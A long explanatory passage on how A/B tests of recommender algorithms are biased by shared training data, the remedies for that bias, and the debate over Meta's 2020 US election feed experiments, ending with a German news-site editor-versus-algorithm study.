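Jeunen simulated five algorithms that had to learn which of eleven items got the most clicks. When they pooled their data, algorithms that always chose the item that looked best did very well, and one that picked at random 5% of the time came last. When each trained only on its own data, the one with random picks came second, because the others could no longer learn from those picks. A simulation with eleven items is far simpler than a real platform, but it shows that pooling data can reverse a ranking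 of algorithms.

A new algorithm may also start at a disadvantage in an experiment. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, note in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that it trains mainly on data from users whose behaviour the old system has shaped. After a full launch, it would have data from its own recommendations.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when competing algorithms in a test learn from shared data. The paper distinguishes this from the ordinary feedback loop, in which an algorithm learns from its own past recommendations. A test should include the effects of the ordinary loop because that loop would continue after launch, whereas the loop between competing algorithms would disappear.

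Their model gives user *i* the outcome

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) · M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the user has the new algorithm and 0 if they have the old one. The first term is the algorithm's basic performance. In the second, M is the number of items available, and δ is how much the algorithm gains from each extra item. The last term adds up what the algorithm learns from other users. The weight wᵢⱼ is large if users *i* and *j* have similar tastes, and g(a, b) is what a user of algorithm *a* gains from data that algorithm *b* produced.

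Suppose each user's weights add up to 1, the first two terms are the same for both algorithms, and the gains are

- g(1,1) = 4 and g(1,0) = 3 for users of the new algorithm
- g(0,1) = 2 and g(0,0) = 1 for users of the old one

Switching everyone from the old algorithm to the new one would raise the average outcome from 1 to 4, an effect of 3. In a test with half the users on each, both algorithms train on an even mix of data from the two. Users of the new algorithm average (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, and users of the old one average (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so the estimated effect is only 2. The test underestimates the effect because the new algorithm produces better data, and mixing the data raises the old algorithm's average and lowers the new one's.

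In general, a simple test with equal groups reports

½ [g(1,1) − g(0,0)] + ½ [g(1,0) − g(0,1)]

The first bracket is the true effect, here 3. The second is the difference between what each algorithm gains from the other's data, here 1. The test's estimate is the average of the two.

### Randomising clusters

One remedy is to group users with similar tastes into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same algorithm. Most of the data that shape a user's recommendations then come from people with the same version. If the algorithm learns about a user only from that user's cluster, the test in the example gives the true effect of 3. If 20% of what it learns comes from other clusters, half of them treated, the test gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. The same method works for contact between friends if the clusters are based on friendships.

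Randomising clusters instead of individual users makes estimates less precise. As a rough rule, Brennan and colleagues say the typical error grows by a factor of √(N/C) when N users form C clusters. With 100 million users in 10,000 clusters, the error would be 100 times as large. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that everybody in a cluster behaves alike. But even a correlation of 0.01 between members of the same cluster would make the error about ten times as large. Habibi and colleagues add that it is often not feasible to define good clusters in a marketplace that changes constantly.

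### Separating the training data

A platform can instead assign users individually and train each algorithm only on data from its own users. This removes the mixing, but each algorithm has only half as much data. In the example, users of the new algorithm now average 4/2 = 2 and users of the old one average 1/2 = 0.5.

| | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch | 4 | 1 | 3 |
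| Simple test | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Clusters, 20% of learning from outside | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Separate data | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

So separating the data makes the estimate worse here. Separating them would work perfectly if the two algorithms gained equally from their own data, because each would then lose the same amount.

The test is much more misleading when the groups are unequal in size. If only 1% of users have the new algorithm, it learns from 1% of the data and its users average 0.04. The old algorithm learns from 99%, and its users average 0.99. The measured difference is −0.95, so the company drops the better algorithm. Engineers can prevent this by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out, though both algorithms then have very little data. Having less data probably harms real algorithms less than this, since the model assumes that every extra record improves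 an algorithm as much as the last.

Engineers also have to store and train two copies of everything. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) note in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this soon becomes impractical for a company that runs many tests at once.

A compromise is to share only some of the records. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) do this in *BAFF* for an advertising company that bids for ad space. Their filter lets the new model train on a record from the old one only if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly and bid a similar amount. In a simulation, they measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained without interference. The distance was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with a filter that kept about 22% of the old model's records.

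Their live test is much less convincing, partly because it covered only one advertiser for three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.6 for the model trained without interference, 20.0 and 24.9 for the two filtered versions, and about half the first model's cost for the pooled and separate versions. But the uncertainty ranges all overlap, and the range for one filtered version ran from 11 to 131.

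### Splitting users and items together

Separating the data doesn't stop boosted items from competing with the rest. To prevent this, a platform can randomly divide its items as well as its users, and show each group of users only its own group of items. If the platform boosts all the creators in one group, they compete only with each other, as they would after a full launch. Brennan and colleagues call this a user-corpus co-diverted experiment.

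Each algorithm now has less data and fewer items to choose from. In the model, splitting everything in half adds a bias of M(δ₀ − δ₁)/2, where δ₁ and δ₀ are the gains per item under the new and old algorithms. The effect of losing items cancels out if both algorithms benefit equally from a large catalogue. If the new one is better at finding the few excellent videos among millions, the test will underestimate its benefit.

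Shen and colleagues measured how splitting creators between groups affects viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by running a split with the same ranking policy in every group. When they cut the share of creators available to a group of 10% of viewers from 70% to 10%, those viewers spent 12.3% less time watching new content from creators they had no connection to. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, that time fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but companies use these tests mainly to study new content.

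It might seem that a big enough platform could avoid this, since a tenth of a vast catalogue is still vast. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how much better the best match is than the rest. They assume that a viewer gets the best of *n* candidate videos, and that the test keeps a share *p* of them. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, where outstanding matches are rare, the proportion of quality lost is roughly

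ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

Keeping a tenth of 1,000 videos loses 31%, and keeping a tenth of a million loses 16%. But if a few videos suit a viewer far better than everything else (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the loss is approximately

1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means more extreme matches. With α = 10, keeping a tenth of the videos loses 21%, however large the platform. The team suggests estimating this loss before a test and choosing the size of the groups accordingly.

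### Switching everyone back and forth

In a switchback experiment, all users have the same version at any given time, and the platform switches between the new and old versions in random order. Users therefore can't talk to or compete with anyone who has the other version at that moment. Si mentions ride-hailing apps, which can use this design to test ways of matching drivers with passengers.

When a platform switches all its users between algorithms, one period affects the next. Li and colleagues describe a shopper who sees a product under the old algorithm and buys it after the switch to the new one. Demand also changes for other reasons, such as rain increasing umbrella sales, so the platform needs many switches to average out the differences. Switching also exposes every user at once to a version that nobody has tested properly.

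Switching does little to solve the problem of shared data unless the periods are long. If an app changes version every day but trains on the past month, both algorithms still learn from a roughly even mix of data from both versions. In the example, the estimated effect would again be about 2. Longer periods would reduce this problem but leave the platform fewer of them to compare.

### Merging two rankings

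To test a change that affects only some items, engineers can merge two rankings, a method called counterfactual interleaving. Suppose a platform wants to test a boost for new videos on a random 1% of them. If it boosts only that 1%, they will jump ahead of other new videos, which wouldn't happen if every new video had the boost. So the system ranks everything twice for each viewer, once with no boost and once with all new videos boosted. It then merges the two rankings into one list, taking the positions of the 1% from the boosted ranking and those of all other videos from the ordinary one.

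The system has to run both rankings on every request, and sometimes a treated and an untreated video will be assigned to the same slot. This is rare if few videos are treated, but a larger test needs a rule for breaking ties. The design works by merging ranked lists, so, as Brennan and colleagues note, it can't test a recommender that shows one item at a time. It also doesn't stop the algorithms from training on the combined results.

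### Weighting the training data

Si proposes keeping all the data but giving each record a different weight for each algorithm. The first step is to train a model that estimates e(x), the probability that a recommendation with features *x* came from the treatment group. If a share *p* of users are in that group, the weights are

e(x)/p for the new algorithm and (1 − e(x))/(1 − p) for the old one

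Suppose half the users are in each group, and long videos make up 75% of recommendations in the treatment group and 25% in the control group. Long videos then make up 50% of the pooled data. A long video has a 75% chance of coming from the treatment group, so its weight for the new algorithm is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A short video's weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The weighted share of long videos is 0.5 × 1.5 = 75%, the same as it would have been if the new algorithm had been running alone.

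In Si's simulations, this method had less bias and less variance than other methods. But the result depends on good estimates of e(x), and Brennan and colleagues doubt that these are easy to get in practice. As in off-policy evaluation, the weights can also become very large. With 1% of users in the treatment group, a record that only the new algorithm could have produced has a weight of 100.

### Prioritised ranking

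Dividing a marketplace in two means that some travellers can't find the hotel they want, and showing different people different prices for the same room may annoy them. Habibi and colleagues designed two-sided prioritised ranking to avoid both problems. In their hotel simulation, it works as follows:

1. Randomly put 25% of hotels in a treated group, 25% in an untreated group and 50% in a placebo group. Raise prices only for the treated hotels, but for all users.
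2. Randomly divide the searches in two. Half list the treated hotels first, then the placebo hotels and then the untreated ones. The other half list them in the opposite order.
3. Leave out hotels that don't fit the search well enough.
4. Compare bookings from the treated hotels at the top of one kind of list with bookings from the untreated hotels at the top of the other.

The placebo hotels keep the comparison fair. Without them, 75% of hotels would be untreated, and the best of those would be better matches than the best of the treated 25%. A trial without any price change provides the baseline for converting the relative difference into a number of bookings.

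Across 500 simulated experiments, the design's estimates averaged a drop of 4.7 points, close to the true 5.0. The method's accuracy relies on people focusing mostly on the top of the list and on each search having plenty of suitable hotels. Both conditions held in the simulation, but nobody has yet reported a live test. Travellers also see hotels in a worse order than usual during the experiment. Because the design rearranges the ranking to create the two groups, it is better suited to testing prices or other item features than to comparing two ranking policies.

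### Simulated users and real countries

In the worked example, clusters did best and separate data did worst. Brennan and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 rounds. Ten new items arrived each round, and the outcome was how often users chose to interact with one. The team compared four algorithms in pairs: random recommendations, perfect recommendations, and two common methods, one based on similar items and the other on similar users.

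The simple test was biased for most pairs of algorithms, and in the worst cases it exaggerated an algorithm's success almost tenfold. Clusters, separate data, and splitting users and items all reduced the size of the bias. Splitting users and items generally worked best and clusters worst, though the order varied with the pair of algorithms and with how neatly users' tastes fell into groups. However, the other two designs could leave an algorithm with too little data, which sometimes pushed the estimate too far in the opposite direction. Clusters avoided this problem.

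The bias often shrank when more users had the algorithm in question. This fits the idea that an algorithm benefits from its competitor's exploration, since a competitor with fewer users does less exploring in total.

There is also some evidence from a real recommender with millions of users. The company randomly assigned whole countries to a version that boosted recently published content. Brennan and colleagues found that engagement with new content rose more in control countries whose viewing had overlapped more with that of treated countries before the test, as would be expected if the algorithms learned from each other. A simple comparison of treated and control countries would therefore have understated how much the boost raised viewing of new content.

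The overlap was not random, so countries with more of it might have been turning to new content anyway. If so, treated countries with a lot of overlap should probably have shown the same pattern, but they showed almost none of it. Brennan and colleagues say that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. It is reasonable evidence that symbiosis bias occurs on a real platform, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in a typical test.

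### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A company that only has to choose between two algorithms will still choose correctly if it estimates an effect of 2 when the true effect is 3, but it would choose the worse algorithm if the estimate had the wrong sign. Li and colleagues therefore ask when a simple test with shared data still identifies the better algorithm.

They model recommenders as bandits, algorithms that learn from experience which of several items is best. In their example, a website recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Each algorithm has to balance recommending the company that looks best (exploiting) with trying the others (exploring). The researchers measure an algorithm by its regret, which is the customer satisfaction lost compared with always recommending the best company.

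The answer depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. If it explores too much, the test usually identifies it correctly as the worse one, because repeatedly sending customers to bad companies keeps hurting its results, however much data it shares. For two standard families of exploring algorithms, the researchers prove that the algorithm that over-explores more has higher regret both alone and in a shared test, at least over a long enough period.

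If the worse algorithm explores too little, the test can rank it above the better one. For example, a "greedy" algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. If the best company's first customer gives it zero, the greedy algorithm may never recommend it again, so its expected regret over T customers grows in proportion to T. But if it shares data with an algorithm that explores, the other algorithm keeps trying the best company and its average recovers. The greedy algorithm then switches to it, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to log T, because it still does the exploring. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, which no longer has the exploring algorithm's data to rely on after launch.

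The simple test can also give the wrong sign in the model of Brennan and colleagues. Suppose the new algorithm is greedy and g(1,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 5, g(0,1) = 1 and g(0,0) = 2. A full switch would lower the average outcome from 2 to 1. But the simple test compares (1 + 5)/2 = 3 with (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, an apparent gain of 1.5. With separate data, the comparison would be 0.5 against 1, so the difference would have the right sign.

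Engineers often don't know in advance whether an algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average outcome across all users as the winning algorithm gets more traffic. The average should rise if that algorithm really is better, but if it falls, the algorithm may have depended on its competitor's exploration.

The warning could come very late, because in their simulation with a greedy algorithm, overall performance dropped sharply only when that algorithm had about 96% of the traffic. On a real platform, overall performance can also fall because of a holiday or a quiet week, so a company would have to rule out such causes before blaming the algorithm. The model also assumes that everyone has the same tastes. A recommender that relies more on each person's own history learns less from other users, so the bias should be smaller.

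## Feed experiments run with the platform's cooperation

Outside researchers need a platform's cooperation to change its ranking or randomise its users from within. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cooperated on an unusually large project on the US presidential election of November 2020. Academics designed the experiments with Meta's researchers, Meta's engineers changed what consenting users saw, and surveys measured those users' political attitudes.

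The team planned 17 papers. The first four came out in July 2023, and three of them covered experiments on the feed. A paper about people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks followed in 2024.

### A chronological feed and a feed without reshares

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta gave a random group of users a chronological feed while a control group kept the algorithmic one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a parallel test ran on Instagram. The political scientist Andrew Guess was the lead author of the resulting paper.

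The switch changed the feed a lot. People with the chronological feed saw more political posts and more from moderate sources, but less uncivil content and less from sources that shared their politics, according to the summary in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. They also saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) quote this share as 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which makes it about 69% higher in the chronological one (1/0.591 = 1.69).

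Thorp and Vinson (2024) recount in a *Science* editorial, *Context matters in social media*, that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The lost time matters when comparing feeds, because someone whose feed has a 69% higher share of untrustworthy posts but who scrolls past 30% fewer posts overall sees only about 18% more untrustworthy posts.

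In another three-month trial, Meta removed all reshares (posts that one user passes on from another) from the feeds of a random group of users. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that the group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. But they knew less about the news, at least within the sample, so reshares had apparently been informing people as well as misleading them.

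### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Many people blame online echo chambers for political polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when Facebook shows users less content from like-minded sources.

An internal Facebook model scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and pages and groups got the average score of their audiences. For a random half of the participants, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. It used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. The trial ran on the same dates as the chronological feed trial, and the final sample had 23,377 people.

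| Share of what people saw | Ordinary feed | Reduced feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Repeat posters of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The share of like-minded content fell by about a third, and was replaced mostly by content from sources on neither side. People spent about as much time on Facebook as before (−0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.004). They clicked on, liked and shared less like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but when they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to engage with it.

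None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. They included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data rule out effects larger than about 0.1. The eighth estimate, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. If anything, these people became slightly more partisan, though the result was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes.

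By one estimate, affective polarisation in the US has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would equal nearly five years of growth. The trial rules out a dramatic effect but not one equal to several years of that growth, though the best estimate from the data is still close to zero.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off the platform entirely, rather than changing only their feeds. Everyone in the study had been spending over a quarter of an hour a day on the platform in question, and the final samples were 19,857 people for Facebook and 15,585 for Instagram. A random 27% got $150 for staying away during the six weeks before election day. The control group got $25 for staying away for only the first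 week, so that both groups had a similar experience of signing up and logging off.

Some people in the treatment group logged back in. During the five weeks when only that group was supposed to be away, the payment cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83% relative to the control group. The researchers therefore used random assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

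People who left Facebook spent an estimated 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. Control users spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app, so most of the freed time went to something other than these apps. After the payments ended, the group that had left still spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group through the end of December.

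| Effect of leaving (95% interval) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.062 to 0.000 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Polarisation on issues | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Net vote for Trump | −0.046 to −0.005 | −0.012 to 0.034 |

The first four rows are in standard deviations. In the last row, a vote for Trump is 1, a vote for Biden is −1 and anything else is 0.

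Political participation clearly fell, by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change detectably, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

The knowledge result combines two estimates that partly cancel out. People who left Facebook became worse at recognising real news events (−0.098) and perhaps slightly better at telling true stories from false ones in circulation (+0.042, not significant after adjustment).

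Allcott and colleagues also report that leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, although the effect narrowly missed their preset significance threshold. The best estimate corresponds to 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote among participants. An effect of that size could decide a close election if it were real and applied to everyone, so "no significant effect" is a poor summary of the result.

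An earlier experiment, run without Meta's help before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 standard deviations, well outside the 2020 range. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get political content from so many sources during a presidential campaign that losing one makes less difference. The two experiments also measured polarisation on different issues.

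Other trials from the 2020 election had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Hiding political ads from a random subset of them for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. For that user, a 70% cut changes fewer than one post in a hundred, so a large average effect would have been surprising.

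### The emergency changes to the ranking

An experiment whose control group uses a platform's ordinary algorithm is easiest to interpret if that algorithm doesn't change during the trial. It did change during the chronological-feed trial. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

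Bagchi and colleagues looked for signs of these changes in a separate Meta dataset on how often users saw links to news sites. It covered more than a thousand outlets, which they classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the trial. They argue that a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may have come from the emergency changes.

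As a rough calculation, suppose the changes caused the entire 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed. During the trial, the untrustworthy share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1% of the share in the chronological feed, a gap of 41%. If the drop had lasted the whole trial, the figure without the changes would have been 0.591/0.76, or 78%, a gap of 22%. The drop began on election day, so it covers only the last 51 of the trial's 91 days, and averaging it over the whole trial gives a gap of about 32%. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still show a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

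Both figures are uncertain. The trial counted posts from any source with at least two misinformation reports, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to badly rated outlets. Bagchi and colleagues note that falsehoods about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside Thorp and Vinson's editorial. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the original paper than a letter would provide. Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in the paper that another ranking system might have given different results, but had not reported the emergency changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* complains more broadly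 that none of the original publications from these collaborations explicitly mentioned the changes.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw. If Facebook's feed showed unusually little untrustworthy news that autumn, the trial compared a chronological feed with a better algorithm than the usual one, and nobody knows how attitudes would have differed under the usual one. The trial that cut untrustworthy sources by 70% suggests that a 25% change would not have moved the average person's attitudes much within a few weeks. But that trial took place during the same election, so its control group may also have had the emergency ranking.

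Bagchi and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company that knows researchers are watching could temporarily improve its feed, which better statistics cannot fix. The academics registered their analysis plans in advance, but nothing obliged Meta to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, and the prospect of post-election unrest is enough to explain the changes. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that results become outdated as platforms change, which happens even without such a motive. Tucker co-led the academic side of the Meta project.

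### "Independence by permission"

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He watched 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for later collaborations. Wagner explains his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

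The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan, later decisions about the analysis, and the text. The academics took no money from Meta, and the company could not block a paper over results it disliked. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication.

Meta controlled the conditions under which all this happened:

- It paid for the study and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.
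- It kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they couldn't explore the data on their own computers.
- It ruled out new kinds of intervention. Some academics wanted to invent feed designs that might reduce polarisation, and Meta limited them to simpler changes such as a chronological feed.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. For one paper, they asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether the earlier refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The missing data matter because researchers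 need to know who someone's friends are to estimate the kind of indirect effect that the voting experiment found.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them first, so the first headlines were largely about Facebook not being to blame. Wagner notes that this order could have an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

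Hunt Allcott, a lead author of the deactivation paper, has a more favourable view of such partnerships. His conference slides, *Research and Data for Regulation of Digital Markets* (Allcott 2025), list what Meta's cooperation made possible, including a larger sample and changes to the ranking itself. But he expects that companies will agree to only "a selected set of experiments", and he doubts that a regulator could easily force them to run others. If companies mostly agree to experiments that they expect to be harmless, the published results will look reassuring even if researchers report them all honestly.

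### From individuals to a society

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, argues that even if all the trials were right about their participants, we would still learn little from them about what social media has done to a country. The paper gives four reasons why short trials on individuals tend to understate such effects: collective outcomes, hysteresis, feedback and spillover.

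The researchers who ran the trials concede much of this. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use, and that reducing like-minded content might calm people less than increasing it would inflame them. They chose a reduction for ethical reasons. Allcott and colleagues warn that eliminating Facebook could change how people get information and what the media cover. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring the null results are.

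A society can change by more than the sum of the direct effects on its members. The critics cite Facebook's 2010 voting message, which led to an estimated 340,000 extra votes in total, more than five times the 60,000 it produced directly. If changes in hostility towards the other party spread among friends in the same proportion, the estimated reduction from leaving Facebook would grow from 0.031 to 0.18 standard deviations, or more than eight years of the national trend.

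That calculation shows how much the unit of analysis might matter, but there is no evidence that hostility spreads the way voting does. The intervals for the direct effect also include zero or come very close to it, and if that effect is zero, friends have nothing to pass on. The argument is stronger for influences that don't pass through the participants. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an observational study that measured a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians online and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil posts received. Everyone in a trial hears those politicians, whichever feed they have.

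**Hysteresis** is when an effect persists after its cause is gone. If a random group of long-time users stopped using Duolingo, a language-learning app, for a week, they would still speak their new language, but this wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a person whom Facebook polarised over ten years may not become moderate in three months, and the accounts that algorithms led them to follow remain in their network.

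The evidence for hysteresis is mixed. As hysteresis would predict, switching people on X to the algorithmic feed changed some of their political views, but switching others off it did not. In another experiment on X, however, raising and lowering people's exposure to hostile political posts shifted their feelings by comparable amounts in opposite directions, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. Perhaps people's feelings recover quickly but their habits in following accounts do not. Nyhan and colleagues also found that results did not differ with how long people had been on Facebook, although even fairly recent members had had time to be influenced.

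Hysteresis is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what Facebook did to American politics between 2006 and 2020. It matters less to a regulator deciding whether to require a different feed next year, because the users will already have long histories on the platform. For that decision, a small effect of removal is the relevant answer, at least for the first few months.

Effects can grow, fade or change sign over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the trials to a two-week study of giving up smoking, which would show that quitters become irritable and gain weight but miss the health benefits that appear much later. The feedback loop between a recommender and its users' tastes may also take longer than six weeks to show.

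This is a good reason to distrust short trials, but they can be wrong in either direction. They understate the eventual effect when a loop reinforces itself and overstate it when people get bored or adapt. The celebrity sleep reminders had both kinds of result, since their effect on overall use faded while late-night use stayed higher.

As in Twitter's holdback, people with a chronological feed still got posts that others had found through the algorithm and reshared. In the like-minded trial, Facebook could only reorder what participants' friends and pages had posted, and nearly all of those people had the usual algorithm. This spillover makes the two groups more alike and pulls the estimated effects towards zero.

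This argument is sound, and it probably applies most strongly to the chronological trial. But the researchers measured what people saw, so the exposure figures already include this dilution and show how different the two groups' feeds were. The share of like-minded content still fell by 17.5 percentage points. It remains unknown how people's posting would have changed if everyone had had the new feed.

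### When trials on individuals overstate

Spillover can also make an effect look too big, as with competing videos or hotels. The fall in political participation among people who left Facebook may be an example. They stopped posting about politics and signing petitions partly because the conversation continued on Facebook without them. If Facebook had closed for everyone, much of that activity would probably have moved to other sites, and total participation might have fallen by less. Their knowledge of the news might also have fallen by less, since publishers would have looked for other ways to reach them.

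Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that experiments can overestimate effects, and give X's Community Notes programme as an example. The programme attaches user-written corrections to misleading posts, and in experiments these notes have a fairly large effect on the people who see them. But a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election, predicted that the programme would hardly change total exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts reach most of their audience before a note appears and many misleading posts never get one. Later observational work confirmed that the notes came too slowly to reduce engagement with misinformation significantly.

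They still expect the bias to run mostly towards zero. That is a reasonable default for trials that change one person's feed and leave the rest of the network alone. It is a much weaker basis for correcting results in general, because nobody has measured the size of the bias for polarisation, and a null result is not evidence of harm just because the trial might have missed it.

### Experiments, observation and theory together

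The critics want experiments to continue, but with different units of randomisation and narrower questions. Researchers could randomise clusters instead of individuals, such as groups of friends, online communities or towns. One study randomised topic-based forums on Reddit, and others have randomised municipalities.

Feed experiments run with a platform's cooperation would also test specific changes that the platform could make, instead of asking "Is social media harmful?" A regulator can do more with evidence on whether engagement-based ranking leads teenagers to overuse an app than with an estimate of the average effect of all social media on everybody. Experiments can also keep small changes in place for longer than people will agree to give up a platform.

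Even large experiments cover a limited time, so the paper proposes combining them with observational data and mechanistic models. Observational data show trends over years and across whole populations. Researchers then put the individual effects from experiments into a model that simulates how people influence each other, and check whether it reproduces those trends. Community Notes is the paper's best example, since the experiment, the model and the observational data each supplied something the others lacked.

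If methods with different weaknesses agree, they are unlikely all to be wrong for the same reason. The proposal is less useful when they disagree, as they do on polarisation. The long-run trend is also hard to interpret, because affective polarisation in the US was rising decades before Facebook existed. A model could fit the rise after 2006 with either a large effect of social media or a continuation of the earlier trend.

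The paper also mentions convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology for finding causes in time series. If foxes affect the number of rabbits, then the history of the rabbit population should contain information about the foxes, and the method tests whether researchers can recover it. It can detect influence in both directions, such as when a user's tastes and a recommender affect each other. The paper describes applying it to social media only as conceivable.

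They also ask for common outcome measures, a more ordinary request that would help immediately. Different teams may use different questions to measure affective polarisation, which makes it hard to compare an experiment with a long-running survey.

### Editors against an algorithm at a German news site

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) worked with a major German news site for more than 20 weeks to compare its editors with a recommender. In the control condition, an editor ordered all the articles on the homepage. In the treatment condition, the editor's first three articles stayed in place, and the algorithm filled the fourth slot with whichever remaining article the reader was most likely to click.

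Readers did not know about the experiment, so they could not select themselves into it. One reader's clicks on the fourth slot also depend very little on which version other readers get, except through what the algorithm learns from everyone's clicks.

The algorithm raised clicks on the slot by about 4% on average. When it had little data about a reader and relied on what others were reading, it did worse than the editor. For readers with 50 visits, it got 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added less and less. Editors also got more clicks than the algorithm on days with surprising news. Then a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data for a week, and its clicks fell below the editors'. Clicks fell even among readers with long histories, though less than among others, so the algorithm needed recent data as well as a lot of data.

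The researchers also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how varied each person's reading was. The index adds up the squared share of each news category, so a higher score means narrower reading. A reader who splits their clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one who reads 80% sport and 20% politics scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

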